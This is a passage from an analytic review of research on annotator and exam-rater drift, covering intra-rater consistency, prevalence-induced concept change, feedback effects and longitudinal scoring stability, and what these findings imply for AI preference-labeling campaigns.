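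Individual raters were about equally inconsistent. The most consistent rater repeated 81.5 percent of their labels and the least consistent 67.5 percent, so removing one or two people would not have improved consistency much. The whole pool may have been less consistent, because only 16 of the 30 people who began the first task finished both rounds of all four tasks, and those who left may have been less careful.

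Random inconsistency could account for all of these changes. On the offensive language task, which has two labels, raters who gave their usual answer 85 percent of the time would produce about the figure in the table. The researchers measured how often labels changed, but not whether they changed mostly toward "offensive" or away from it.

Two studies varied the time between a rater's first and second annotation of the same items. In 2010, Li and colleagues had raters match words in a sentence with words in its translation, then repeat the task after one week, two weeks or a month. Consistency fell steadily as the interval grew. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found the same in 2017 for intervals from a few minutes to a few days. Over minutes or days, consistency may fall because raters forget their first answers. Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for the difference between two weeks and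 a month, so the 2010 result is better evidence that raters' standards changed.

Most projects that repeat items can't make this comparison. Of the 56 papers in the review that reported intra-rater agreement, 15 gave too little information to work out the interval between ratings, and most of the others repeated items within a single session. A repeat after 20 minutes can reveal slips and confusing items, but it leaves hardly any time for the annotator's standard to change.

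The researchers also proposed sorting items by both kinds of agreement. If raters repeat their own labels but disagree with one another, they probably hold different views. If they agree with one another but contradict their own earlier labels, something may have changed the whole pool's judgment. The researchers suggest changing attitudes after the #MeToo movement as a possible example. A pool that switched together from short kettle answers to long ones would also produce this second pattern. The first pattern appeared in 14.5 percent of the texts and the second in about 9 percent.

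An attempt to confirm these explanations failed. Two postdoctoral researchers read the texts and classified each one as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The kappa between them ranged from 0.02 for anaphora to 0.47 for entailment, and their classifications didn't predict how consistent the raters had been. A vendor that finds an unstable label is therefore unlikely to learn the reason by rereading the item.

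### A month of labeling social influence

Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, looked at which labels raters abandoned and which they adopted. Their 25 raters read AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence an adolescent. They marked which of 20 techniques each dialogue contained, such as flattery or "door-in-the-face", where a person makes an outrageous request first so that the next one seems reasonable. They also described in their own words the speaker's intentions, the target's reaction and the possible consequences. Ten were psychologists or communication experts. The other 15 were adolescents, parents and teachers, whom the researchers counted as non-experts.

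Each rater labeled 30 dialogues in the first week, then attended a calibration session where the researchers answered questions and cleared up misunderstandings without discussing any particular dialogue. The raters each labeled another 174 or 175 dialogues over the next two weeks, and in the last week they labeled the original 30 again from scratch. Five raters, one from each background, shared each set of 30, so the comparison between the first and last weeks covers 150 dialogues.

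Raters' labels from the first and last weeks had an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44, calculated with a version that gives partial credit when two sets of techniques overlap. Experts were more consistent (0.51) than non-experts (0.39). Raters kept an average of 65 percent of their original labels across the techniques.

Agreement between different raters hardly changed. Alpha rose from 0.319 to 0.327 for the whole pool, but the change wasn't statistically significant. It went from 0.383 to 0.405 among experts and from 0.290 to 0.286 among non-experts.

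The total number of technique labels was almost the same in the first week (1,821) and the last (1,816), but only because the two groups moved in opposite directions. The experts' average rose from 2.06 techniques per dialogue to 2.29, while the non-experts' fell from 2.68 to 2.51, which narrowed the gap from 0.62 to 0.22. The two groups had come to expect a similar number of techniques in a dialogue, though they still often disagreed about which ones.

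Raters chose the technique "labeling" 46 percent more often in the last week and "liking" 25 percent less often, and in 15 cases a rater replaced "liking" with "labeling". Random inconsistency should leave the totals about the same, so this looks like drift. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had predicted these two changes, since the largest of 20 changes will be large partly by chance.

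### Learning or a new vocabulary

Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that raters refined broad, intuitive categories into more specific ones. Suppose a boy in one of the dialogues tells a girl, "You're the brave one, so you'll try it first." A rater might at first mark this as "liking" because he sounds friendly, and a month later as "labeling" because he has given the girl a reputation to live up to. The rater may now understand better what he is doing, or she may have understood all along and since learned the project's name for it.

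The written answers are evidence that the raters' vocabulary did not simply narrow. When raters described the consequences a second time, their perspective was broader in 44 percent of the comparisons with their first answers and narrower in 23 percent. Experts listed 3.27 consequences per dialogue, up from 2.28, while the number listed by non-experts barely changed. A language model first coded the answers without being given the week they came from, and experts checked its coding.

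But the raters had read these dialogues before. Someone who already knows how a conversation ends can spend the second reading thinking about its consequences, without having become better at recognizing influence. To separate skill from familiarity, the researchers could also have given raters 30 new dialogues of similar difficulty in the last week.

The raters reported being more certain of their answers, averaging 3.92 on a five-point scale compared with 3.67 in the first week, and spent about 5.9 minutes on each dialogue, down from 6.6. But they also found the work more demanding and rated their own performance lower. The researchers compare this to a stage of learning in which people become aware of their mistakes. The raters may also have been tired after a month of similar dialogues.

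As a more direct test of quality, the researchers trained AI models on the labels from each week. They scored the models by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of techniques that both the model and the raters marked, divided by the number that either marked. With 30 example dialogues, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.521 using the first week's labels and 0.536 using the last week's. A smaller, fine-tuned Llama model scored 0.268 and 0.275. These scores counted only techniques that at least three of the five raters had marked. When the researchers lowered the threshold to two raters, the difference between the first and last weeks was too small to distinguish from random variation.

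The higher scores don't show whether raters had learned to see more. The test's correct answers were labels from the same pool of raters, given during the middle two weeks. Like the last week's labels, they came after the calibration session, while the first week's came before it. A model trained on the last week's labels would therefore score higher even if the session had only taught raters which names to use. A fairer test would use a separate set of dialogues labeled by experts who had never met the raters. If the model trained on the last week's labels also predicted the experts' answers better, the evidence that raters had learned to see more would be much stronger.

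### Falling agreement on Setswana tweets

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, agreement fell sharply over about ten weeks. Three undergraduate native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, labeled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They practiced on 65 tweets in two rounds and discussed their disagreements, then labeled the rest in seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May.

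Randolph's kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.82 in the fourth, then dropped to 0.64 in the fifth and ended at 0.60 in the seventh. Kappa for the whole campaign was 0.76, which is "excellent" by a common convention.

The labeling software recorded the time of every label, so the researchers could also compare tweets by how long it took all three raters to label them.

| Time between the first and last rater's label | Tweets | Kappa |
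|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The researchers think that people who label a tweet at the same time are likely to have similar energy levels and to interpret borderline cases similarly. When more time passes between their labels, other work may subtly shift their criteria. Agreement was related to this time gap, but not meaningfully to the length of a tweet or the time a rater spent on it.

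Their explanation doesn't fit the middle of the table very well. If raters' criteria or energy gradually diverged, three people who labeled a tweet within an hour of each other should agree more than three whose labels were spread over most of a day, but kappa is 0.80 in both cases. The first big drop comes as soon as the gap exceeds one minute.

Contact between the raters could explain that fall. By the later batches they were labeling a tweet roughly every ten seconds. At that speed, someone who works 10 percent more slowly than a colleague falls a minute behind after 60 tweets. All three labeled 901 tweets within a minute of each other, so they probably started together and kept waiting for one another. The software hid their labels from each other, but they were students at the same university and could have talked. They may also have worked silently in one room. The researchers didn't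 examine contact between them.

If the raters discussed tweets early on and worked alone later, the first batch's kappa of 0.92 overstated their agreement, and the last batch's 0.60 may be closer to the true level. Kappa would then have fallen without any change in how they judged tweets.

The time gap is also hard to separate from the stage of the campaign. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches but more than 20 days in the seventh. The tweets in the top row of the table therefore probably come mostly from early batches, when the raters had just finished training. The first three batches also fell during normal lectures, whereas the fifth coincided with end-of-quarter tests and deadlines, and the seventh extended into preparation for the end of the semester. Busy students might spread their work over more days and also pay less attention to it, in which case the long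 gaps would accompany low agreement without causing it.

The researchers could partly check this with their existing data by comparing short and long gaps within the same batch. A new campaign could provide a better test if the batches that raters label at the same time were chosen at random and the raters sat in separate rooms.

In the training batch, raters gave the same label to about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in a row on average. The average rose to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, and the increase was clear for two of the three raters. The researchers interpret these longer runs as labeling on autopilot, another possible sign of inattention.

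But longer runs can also appear when a rater uses one label more often. If a rater labels each tweet independently and uses label $i$ for a share $p_i$ of them, the average run length is about

$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The shares in the finished dataset (15 percent positive, 42 percent negative and 43 percent neutral) give an average run of 1.62. If a rater shifted to 10 percent positive, 30 percent negative and 60 percent neutral, her average run would rise to 1.85, even if she read every tweet carefully. Such a shift is plausible, because most of the disagreements were between "negative" and "neutral". The shift could mean that the rater had drifted toward "neutral" or that later batches contained more neutral tweets. To test for autopilot, the researchers would have to compare each rater's runs with the runs expected from that rater's mix of labels in the same batch.

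No rater saw the same tweet twice, except perhaps in discussion. The falling kappa is a good warning of a problem with the labels, but it can't show which rater changed or in what direction. One rater could have caused most of the drop, as in the fourth round of training for Tan and colleagues' news dataset.

### Stable accuracy over several months

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) found very little decline in a much larger set of records, about nine million labels and short texts that people on Mechanical Turk had produced for an image dataset. The raters' tasks were to describe part of a picture, such as a dog jumping to catch a frisbee, to write questions and answers about a picture, and to check whether those questions and answers were right. The description task lasted nine months, and the other two lasted three months.

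The researchers concentrated on people who had completed at least 100 tasks, each of which contained several items.

| Task | Raters | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9 percent | 96.6 percent |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4 percent | 87.5 percent |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1 percent | 89.0 percent |

A typical rater's accuracy rose or fell by only about three points, so the averages don't hide large changes in opposite directions. Those who checked answers also became faster, going from 4.5 seconds per item to less than 3.4. Among people who wrote at least 200 sets of questions, accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their work to within 3.4 points on average, compared with an error of 6.9 points from assuming that everyone would perform at the group's average.

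Only 657 of the 2,674 people who described images chose to stay long enough to complete 100 tasks, and anyone whose work was getting worse may have left before then.

Accuracy also meant agreement with a majority of other raters, so this measure can't detect a shift that all raters share. Hata and colleagues partly addressed this by having new raters recheck 15,000 items six months later. The new majority reached the same verdict on 99.3 percent of them. Because most items were correct, many verdicts would match by chance. If 95 percent were correct, two unrelated sets of verdicts would match about 90 percent of the time. But 99.3 percent is far higher, so the pool's standard for these factual questions seems to have barely moved.

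Raters' work can also change in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. As raters gained experience, their writing became slightly more repetitive. About 7 percent of those who described images settled into sentences that would fit almost any picture, which passed because they were true. A vendor that pays people to write ideal chatbot answers could have the same problem without noticing if reviewers only look for errors.

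Hata and colleagues also tested whether raters were aiming for the minimum quality that would get them paid. They randomly assigned 1,134 raters to a pass mark of either 96 or 70 percent on questions with known answers, and told only some of them their scores and the pass mark. Average accuracy was between 93 and 95 percent in all four groups, with no significant effect of the pass mark. However, of 267 raters who could see that they needed 96 percent, 200 quit once their score fell below it. A vendor that raises its pass mark and then sees better work may therefore have lost its weaker raters without making anyone more accurate.

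Hata's results are compatible with a quarter of labels changing in two weeks. It is much easier to judge whether a zebra in a photograph has stripes than whether a post is offensive, and *Consistency is Key* used texts chosen because people had disagreed about them. A rater can also be 88 percent accurate in both March and June while making mistakes on different items. Hata's raters also weren't closely supervised, unlike those in the meme campaign, who made errors less often after weekly meetings with an expert. The image records are good evidence that months of repetitive work needn't make people careless, but much weaker evidence about matters of taste or rules that raters have to interpret.

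### Categories that widen as examples become rare

Even a careful rater may change her standard because the other items in her queue have changed. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this with colored dots in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. In their first experiment, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue.

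For one group, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. These students judged the last 200 dots by the same standard as the first 200. For the other group, the share of dots from the blue end fell in steps from 50 to 6 percent. As blue dots became rare, these students began to call some dots blue they had called purple before. Both groups did the same amount of work, so tiredness and practice can't explain the difference.

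The effect appeared even when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become less common, and when the share fell suddenly instead of gradually. In another experiment, with 91 students, the researchers asked some of them to judge the same dot the same way throughout, and offered some of these a chance to win $10 for being consistent. The instruction alone didn't reduce the shift. Adding the chance to win money reduced it by roughly 30 percent on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed and students called fewer dots blue.

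Levari and colleagues found the same pattern in more complicated judgments. People saw more neutral faces as threatening as threatening faces became rare, and they rejected more ambiguous research proposals as unethical ones became rare. The proposal task is the closest of these to an AI annotation campaign, because people had to read a text and decide whether it was acceptable.

This matters to developers because they try to make their models' failures rarer. Suppose raters flag dangerous answers from a chatbot. Of the first 1,000 answers, 200 are clearly dangerous and 300 are borderline. Raters flag all the clearly dangerous answers and 20 percent of the borderline ones, or 260 in total. After more training, the chatbot gives only 20 clearly dangerous answers in 1,000, and still 300 borderline ones. By the original standard, raters would flag 80. If they now flag half of the borderline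 answers, they flag 170.

The developer would conclude that the flagged share had fallen from 26 to 17 percent, when by a constant standard it had fallen to 8 percent. If the developer trained its next model on these labels, the model might also learn to refuse borderline requests that the first raters had considered acceptable. Gold items drawn from obvious cases wouldn't reveal the problem, because in the experiments the change mainly affected ambiguous cases.

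The experiments don't show how large the effect would be in a real campaign. The students judged hundreds of dots in one session and saw each for half a second. A rater with an 83-page guideline has more guidance than someone deciding what counts as blue. Choosing between two answers also doesn't require such a cutoff, although deciding whether to reject both does. Ratings of how much better one answer is might also shift if raters began to treat small flaws as large ones once large flaws had become rare. At Meta, raters called more pairs nearly tied as the models improved, so any such shift in their standard was too small to keep "significantly better" as common as before.

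### Feedback can reverse the effect

Other research had found the opposite problem, for example that people searching simulated airport X-rays miss more weapons when weapons are rare. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) shows that feedback can determine which effect occurs.

One study analyzed results from 51 people on Mechanical Turk, each of whom judged one series of dots with feedback after every answer and another without any. In both series, the share of dots from the blue end of the color range fell from 50 to 10 percent. As blue dots became rare, people called more dots blue when they got no feedback, as in the earlier experiments, and fewer when they did. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had received feedback in their first series didn't widen the category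 in their second.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are rarely answering "blue" and begin to say it more often. People with feedback, they suggest, notice that most of their mistakes now come from saying "blue" when they shouldn't, so they say it less often.

Frequent feedback on a vendor's gold items might therefore not keep raters to their original standard. If dangerous answers are rare, raters who hear about each false alarm may become reluctant to flag anything doubtful. The experiments compared feedback on every item with no feedback, but most raters probably receive feedback on only a small share of their work, so we can't tell from these results which way their standard would shift.

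Feedback also brought people's boundaries between blue and purple closer together, because the researchers marked answers against an arbitrary dividing line they had chosen. It did not make people better at distinguishing the colors, so someone who measured only agreement could easily have mistaken the shared convention for better color discrimination.

A developer could reduce both effects by keeping the share of failures in the queue roughly constant. As the chatbot improves, the developer could add dangerous answers from older versions and exclude them when calculating the new version's failure rate. Repeating some borderline answers from the first week would show whether the raters' standard had still widened.

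### Missing evidence on preferences

These studies measure judgments about tweets, dialogues, photographs and colored dots. None of them follows trained raters comparing chatbot answers over the course of a campaign. The conflicting scores in the PRISM dataset are for AI answers, but they come from untrained raters.

The most useful missing measurement would repeat the same comparisons at several intervals. Suppose 40 trained raters each judge 90 pairs of answers in the first week. They judge 30 of these pairs again after two days, another 30 after two weeks and the last 30 after five weeks, all under the same guideline. If 20 percent of labels change at every interval, and about as many changes favor longer answers as shorter ones, the cause is probably random inconsistency. If the share rises from 20 to 25 percent across the intervals and most of the additional changes favor longer answers,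 the raters have drifted.

That would give 1,200 repeated labels at each interval. If the labels were independent, a comparison of two intervals would detect a rise from 20 to 25 percent about 84 percent of the time. The real chance would be somewhat lower because labels from the same person tend to be similar.

The developer would also need to record what feedback raters received and whether they discussed their work, since either could explain a change. To test whether seeing fewer flawed answers changes raters' preferences, it could randomly divide them into two groups, showing one group steadily fewer flawed answers between the repeated pairs and the other a constant share. If only the first group changed its labels, the developer would have a reason to adjust the queue before retraining anyone.

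## Changes in judgment measured in exam scoring

Exam boards have studied drift for decades because an essay should get the same mark whether a rater reads it on the first morning or the last afternoon. Scores should also mean the same thing from year to year, because universities compare this year's applicants with last year's.

The scale of exam scoring makes consistency difficult. In 2024, 1,815 raters scored the work of 389,272 students who took the Advanced Placement (AP) exam in English literature, a college-level test for American high school students (Price, 2024, *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses*). Without a common standard, essay scores vary widely. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) describes a 1961 experiment in which 53 people judged 300 essays, and 94 percent of the essays received at least seven different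 scores.

Boards therefore keep recalibrating their raters. An AP rater writing for Inside Higher Ed describes colleagues reading the same practice essays several times a day and voting on the scores by a show of hands. This helps keep the group's scores consistent, but a rater who sees everyone else vote for a 6 may not admit that she wanted to give a 4.

### Drift within one scoring session

A rater's severity can change within days. In a study by Congdon and McQueen that Park reviews, 16 raters scored the work of 8,285 elementary school students over seven days. The researchers fitted a separate Rasch model for each day and found significant changes in the severity of individual raters. A single correction for each rater would therefore have been wrong on some days.

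AP essays usually receive only one score, so the boards can't compare two raters' scores for the same essay. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP English Literature and Composition Examination* (Wolfe, Myford and colleagues, 2007) describes another way to check raters. Before scoring began, a panel of experienced raters agreed on scores for a set of essays. Raters received copies of these essays as gold items during the session, and the researchers recorded when each rater started and finished every packet.

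In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) analyzed scores from the 2002 exam. Some raters' accuracy changed significantly as scoring progressed, and others changed how they used the scale. However, a test at the 5 percent level would flag about five raters in 100 even if none had changed, so a few significant results don't show that drift is common.

A rater can change how she uses the scale without changing her average score. Suppose she starts giving a 3 to essays that used to get a 2, and a 6 to essays that used to get a 7. If there are equal numbers of both, her average stays the same, but weak students gain a point and strong students lose one. Researchers call this avoidance of the ends of the scale "central tendency".

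Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, studied severity, central tendency and rater experience. Novices, experienced raters and team leaders scored an English essay with similar overall accuracy, and their accuracy changed in similar ways over time. Baird, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems*, cite the study as evidence that accuracy changes very little between the first and last samples of a rater's work. But individual raters' accuracy varied significantly over time.

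*Changes in the severity of marking* (2009) reports on England's 2008 writing tests for 14-year-olds. On the shorter of two tasks, new raters initially gave an average of 0.9 of a mark less than an expert panel, and experienced raters gave 0.4 less. By the fifth check, new raters had become half a mark more lenient, which left them about 0.4 of a mark too strict, and experienced raters had become a quarter of a mark more lenient. Both groups had drifted toward the experts' standard. Most of the other changes in average severity weren't statistically significant.

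These raters knew the agency was monitoring their work and that they could lose their jobs if they did badly, so they may have taken more care over the checks than over ordinary scripts. The agency also used the checks to remove poor raters. Leckie and Baird also studied essays from England's national tests, so the two studies may share some data and shouldn't count as fully independent evidence.

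Hidden checks avoid the first of these problems. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) analyzes 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to gold items mixed in with ordinary answers. The answers were short pieces of writing and research from tests in 11 US states and territories, scored from 0 to 2. On average, raters were 0.15 points away from the expert score, so they matched it roughly 85 percent of the time. The average error changed by less than 0.001 points a day, or less than 0.025 points over 25 days, but individual raters varied considerably from day to day.

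But this study measured the size of errors, not their direction. Suppose a rater at first scores 15 percent of answers one point too low, and later scores 15 percent one point too high. Her average error is 0.15 points both times, although she has become 0.3 points per answer more lenient on average. The steady average is good evidence that raters didn't become careless, but weaker evidence that their severity stayed the same.

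### Feedback and team leaders

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, tried to correct drift during scoring. They estimated, in five successive periods, how severely raters scored an essay for a high school economics exam. Team leaders interpreted these estimates and reported to their raters. Raters moved toward the average, but a planned comparison with a control condition didn't establish that the feedback was responsible.

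As with the bad weeks in Bassi and colleagues' meme campaign, some movement toward the average is likely even without feedback. If half of the variation between raters' first estimates is measurement error, a rater who appears 0.6 points stricter than average will probably appear about 0.3 points stricter next time, even if she hasn't changed. The convergence is evidence against widespread overcorrection, in which strict raters would have become lenient and lenient ones strict. A few raters could still have overcorrected without this showing in the average.

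In an earlier experiment, Wilson and Case gave raters feedback based on half-day estimates of their severity. According to Park, the raters still drifted significantly, and the feedback helped some more than others. The case for feedback is therefore weaker than the falling error rates in the meme campaign might suggest.

Feedback about the pool's average could make scores less accurate. If most raters have become too lenient, the few who still apply the original standard will look too strict, and a leader who asks them to move toward the average spreads the drift. To avoid this, leaders need to check raters' scores against gold items as well as against one another.

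Team leaders can also introduce differences in scoring. Hoskens and Wilson found that one team was significantly stricter than the others. Baird and colleagues studied 567 raters in 110 teams who were preparing to score 22 A-level papers, the exams English students usually take at 18. All the raters heard a presentation from the principal examiner, then discussed sample scripts in teams of about five. Each rater later scored five scripts that the principal examiner had already marked. Differences between teams accounted for 16 percent of the unexplained variation in accuracy, while differences between raters on the same team accounted for 6 percent. Baird and colleagues concluded that supervisors had created different "scoring cultures" during training.

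The usual check partly hid this. Supervisors also reviewed five other scripts from each rater, with the rater's marks visible. On 17 of the 22 papers, raters appeared more accurate by this check than by the principal examiner's marks. A supervisor who has taught her team a lenient reading of the rules will probably apply it when she checks their work, so a vendor should have someone outside the team choose the accepted answers.

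Differences between teams can be small. In the American study from 2022, they accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in accuracy. The scoring company used standardized training, including scripted videos for remote raters, which may have left team leaders less room for their own interpretations. This percentage isn't strictly comparable with the English one, because the English data came from the training phase and included raters who were later rejected.

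### Changes over months and years

Within a single session, the raters have usually all just finished the same training. Keeping a standard from one year to the next is harder because experienced raters leave and students answer new questions.

Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, researchers at an American scoring company, studied rater severity in a multi-state testing program from 2016 to 2018. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarizes their results, which were published in the *Journal of Educational Measurement*. They compared raters' scores with expert scores for gold items, then estimated how any changes in severity would affect students.

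Mathematics scoring was relatively stable, but raters became slightly stricter on short answers in English. On essays, they became slightly stricter about some qualities and moderately more lenient about others. The cumulative effect on a student's result was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide, or at most about 0.2 percent of the range, although even one point could matter to a student just below a cutoff. The company was evaluating its own program, but it used expert scores as the benchmark.

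In *Communal factors in rater severity and consistency over time*, Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou (2024) examined 45 scoring sessions between 2009 and 2019, in which 104 raters assessed 59,899 people taking a test of spoken Finnish as a second language. The raters as a group became somewhat more lenient. Their judgments could be influenced by the lead examiner and by whether training and scoring took place on site or remotely.

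The Finnish researchers used a Rasch model, which may not distinguish a more lenient pool of raters from better speakers. Having current raters rescore old recordings would test this more directly. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, examine how to interpret such checks on written papers.

In a companion paper based on the same sessions, *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal*, Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou found that raters became slightly more lenient as they gained experience. Different types of experience had effects of different sizes, so a single count of years or sessions would predict a rater's severity poorly.

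Raters who skipped sessions were also more likely to score inconsistently. The researchers describe skipping a session as disconnecting from the rater community. Lamprianou likewise found that, among 18 raters of an English writing exam, those who had disengaged from the community were more likely to give unreliable scores. Time away may have weakened their grasp of the standard, but people who skip sessions may also be busier or less interested in the work. To separate these explanations, a board could randomly assign some willing raters to sit out a session, then compare their scores when they return.

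*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) follows a large group of raters in a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency changed over time, so their past results were of limited use for predicting future ones. The pool as a whole became more stable when its members stayed and less stable when many newcomers arrived at once.

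A correction for severity can also go out of date quickly. Park describes a study by Harik and colleagues that adjusted scores on a clinical skills exam for each rater's estimated severity. The adjustments worked well within one or two months, but after five or six they were ineffective and could make the scores worse.

### Whether individual changes cancel out

These studies don't support a single figure for how many raters drift, because the number found depends partly on how often each rater is checked. More frequent checks can detect smaller changes. The evidence is clearer that individual raters often change more than the pool's average does.

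Suppose rater $r$ becomes more severe by $m+u_r$, where $m$ is a change that all raters share and $u_r$ is her own. If $R$ raters do equal amounts of work, the average change is

$$\bar{\Delta}=m+\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}u_r$$

If 100 raters' own changes are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.3 marks, the second term has a standard deviation of only 0.03, so individual changes almost disappear from the average. If the raters instead work in ten equal teams and everyone on a team copies its leader's change, the standard deviation is about 0.09, because there are only ten independent changes to average. The shared change $m$ remains in full, as in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's model.

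Exam boards have to worry about drift in individual raters even when the average across raters is steady, because another rater's leniency doesn't help a student whose essay went to an unusually strict one. An AI developer training one reward model on many people's labels can tolerate more individual drift, but should worry more about changes that raters share.

Individual differences don't cancel perfectly in a reward model either. Suppose half the raters give the short kettle answer a lead of 0.5 points over the long one, and the other half give it a lead of 2.5. The average lead is 1.5, but under the Bradley-Terry formula the reward model learns a lead of about 1.2 from their combined choices. The disagreement weakens the learned preference without changing its direction.

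A rater who becomes stricter may also do less damage than one who becomes worse at telling good work from bad. In Park's simulations, changes in strictness had a minimal effect on how accurately a statistical model sorted essays into score categories, while changes in raters' ability to distinguish between essays had a larger one. The model estimates how strict each rater is, so a strict rater's scores are still useful if they separate strong essays from weak ones. This doesn't apply to raw scores, which aren't corrected for strictness.

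### What carries over to AI campaigns

Exam scoring shows that large pools can maintain a standard for years, but exam raters work under conditions that many AI developers don't provide.

| | Exam scoring | AI preference campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | A rubric for a particular question or type of writing | Rules for many kinds of request, which the developer may revise partway |
| Work to judge | Students' answers to set questions | Answers from models that keep changing |
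| Reference items | Sample answers for each score, chosen by experts | Fewer clear answers, especially on questions of taste |
| Usual label | A score | Often a choice between two answers |

In the American study from 2022, raters had to qualify separately for each question or group of similar questions. They studied sample answers for every score, then had to match the expert scores on at least seven of ten answers in one of two test sets. Afterward, 5 percent of the answers they scored were hidden gold items, and a second rater independently scored 15 percent of all answers. A vendor could copy most of this procedure, including the hidden checks, without knowing what its raters prefer.

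The reassuring figure of less than one point transfers much less well to AI annotation. It comes from a program that had expert scores for comparison and a scale designed to keep the same meaning from year to year. An AI developer may change both the guideline and the chatbot within weeks, and gold items made from an early model's answers may soon look nothing like the answers raters are judging. The developer can add new gold items, as long as it keeps repeating some old ones.

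Severity cancels out when raters choose between two answers, so the Finnish raters' growing leniency wouldn't by itself change which landlord email they preferred. The findings about individual accuracy, team leaders and turnover are more relevant because any of these factors could change how much weight raters give to length or warmth.

Turnover may be a bigger problem in AI work, where projects can start and stop abruptly. Katya's first project paused two days after she began, which left little time to form the community that seems to keep exam raters consistent. A vendor that brings raters back after a long break could give a random half of them a refresher course and have everyone label the same gold items. If the raters who took the course did no better, the vendor could spend the money on something else.

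The previous item can affect a rater's score even when the rater has reference items. In an experiment by Hughes and Keeling that Park reviews, raters who had model essays to refer to still gave an essay a higher score when it followed a poor one. Similarly, a mediocre chatbot answer might seem good after several bad ones, which is one reason to show items in random order.

The most important difference is the purpose of the labels. Exam boards ask raters to apply a rubric, not to say which essay they enjoyed more. A rater who finds a clumsy essay about *The Great Gatsby* charming should still give it the low score the rubric requires. If she does so in June and again the following June, she has remembered and followed the rubric, whether or not she agrees with it.

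The 2022 study also gives some reason to think training supplied much of this standard. Current teachers were no more accurate than other raters, though they should have been if raters had simply brought a professional standard with them. Experience and education made no detectable difference either, but raters who did better on the qualification test were slightly more accurate afterward. Scores that applicants gave before they saw the rubric would be stronger evidence.
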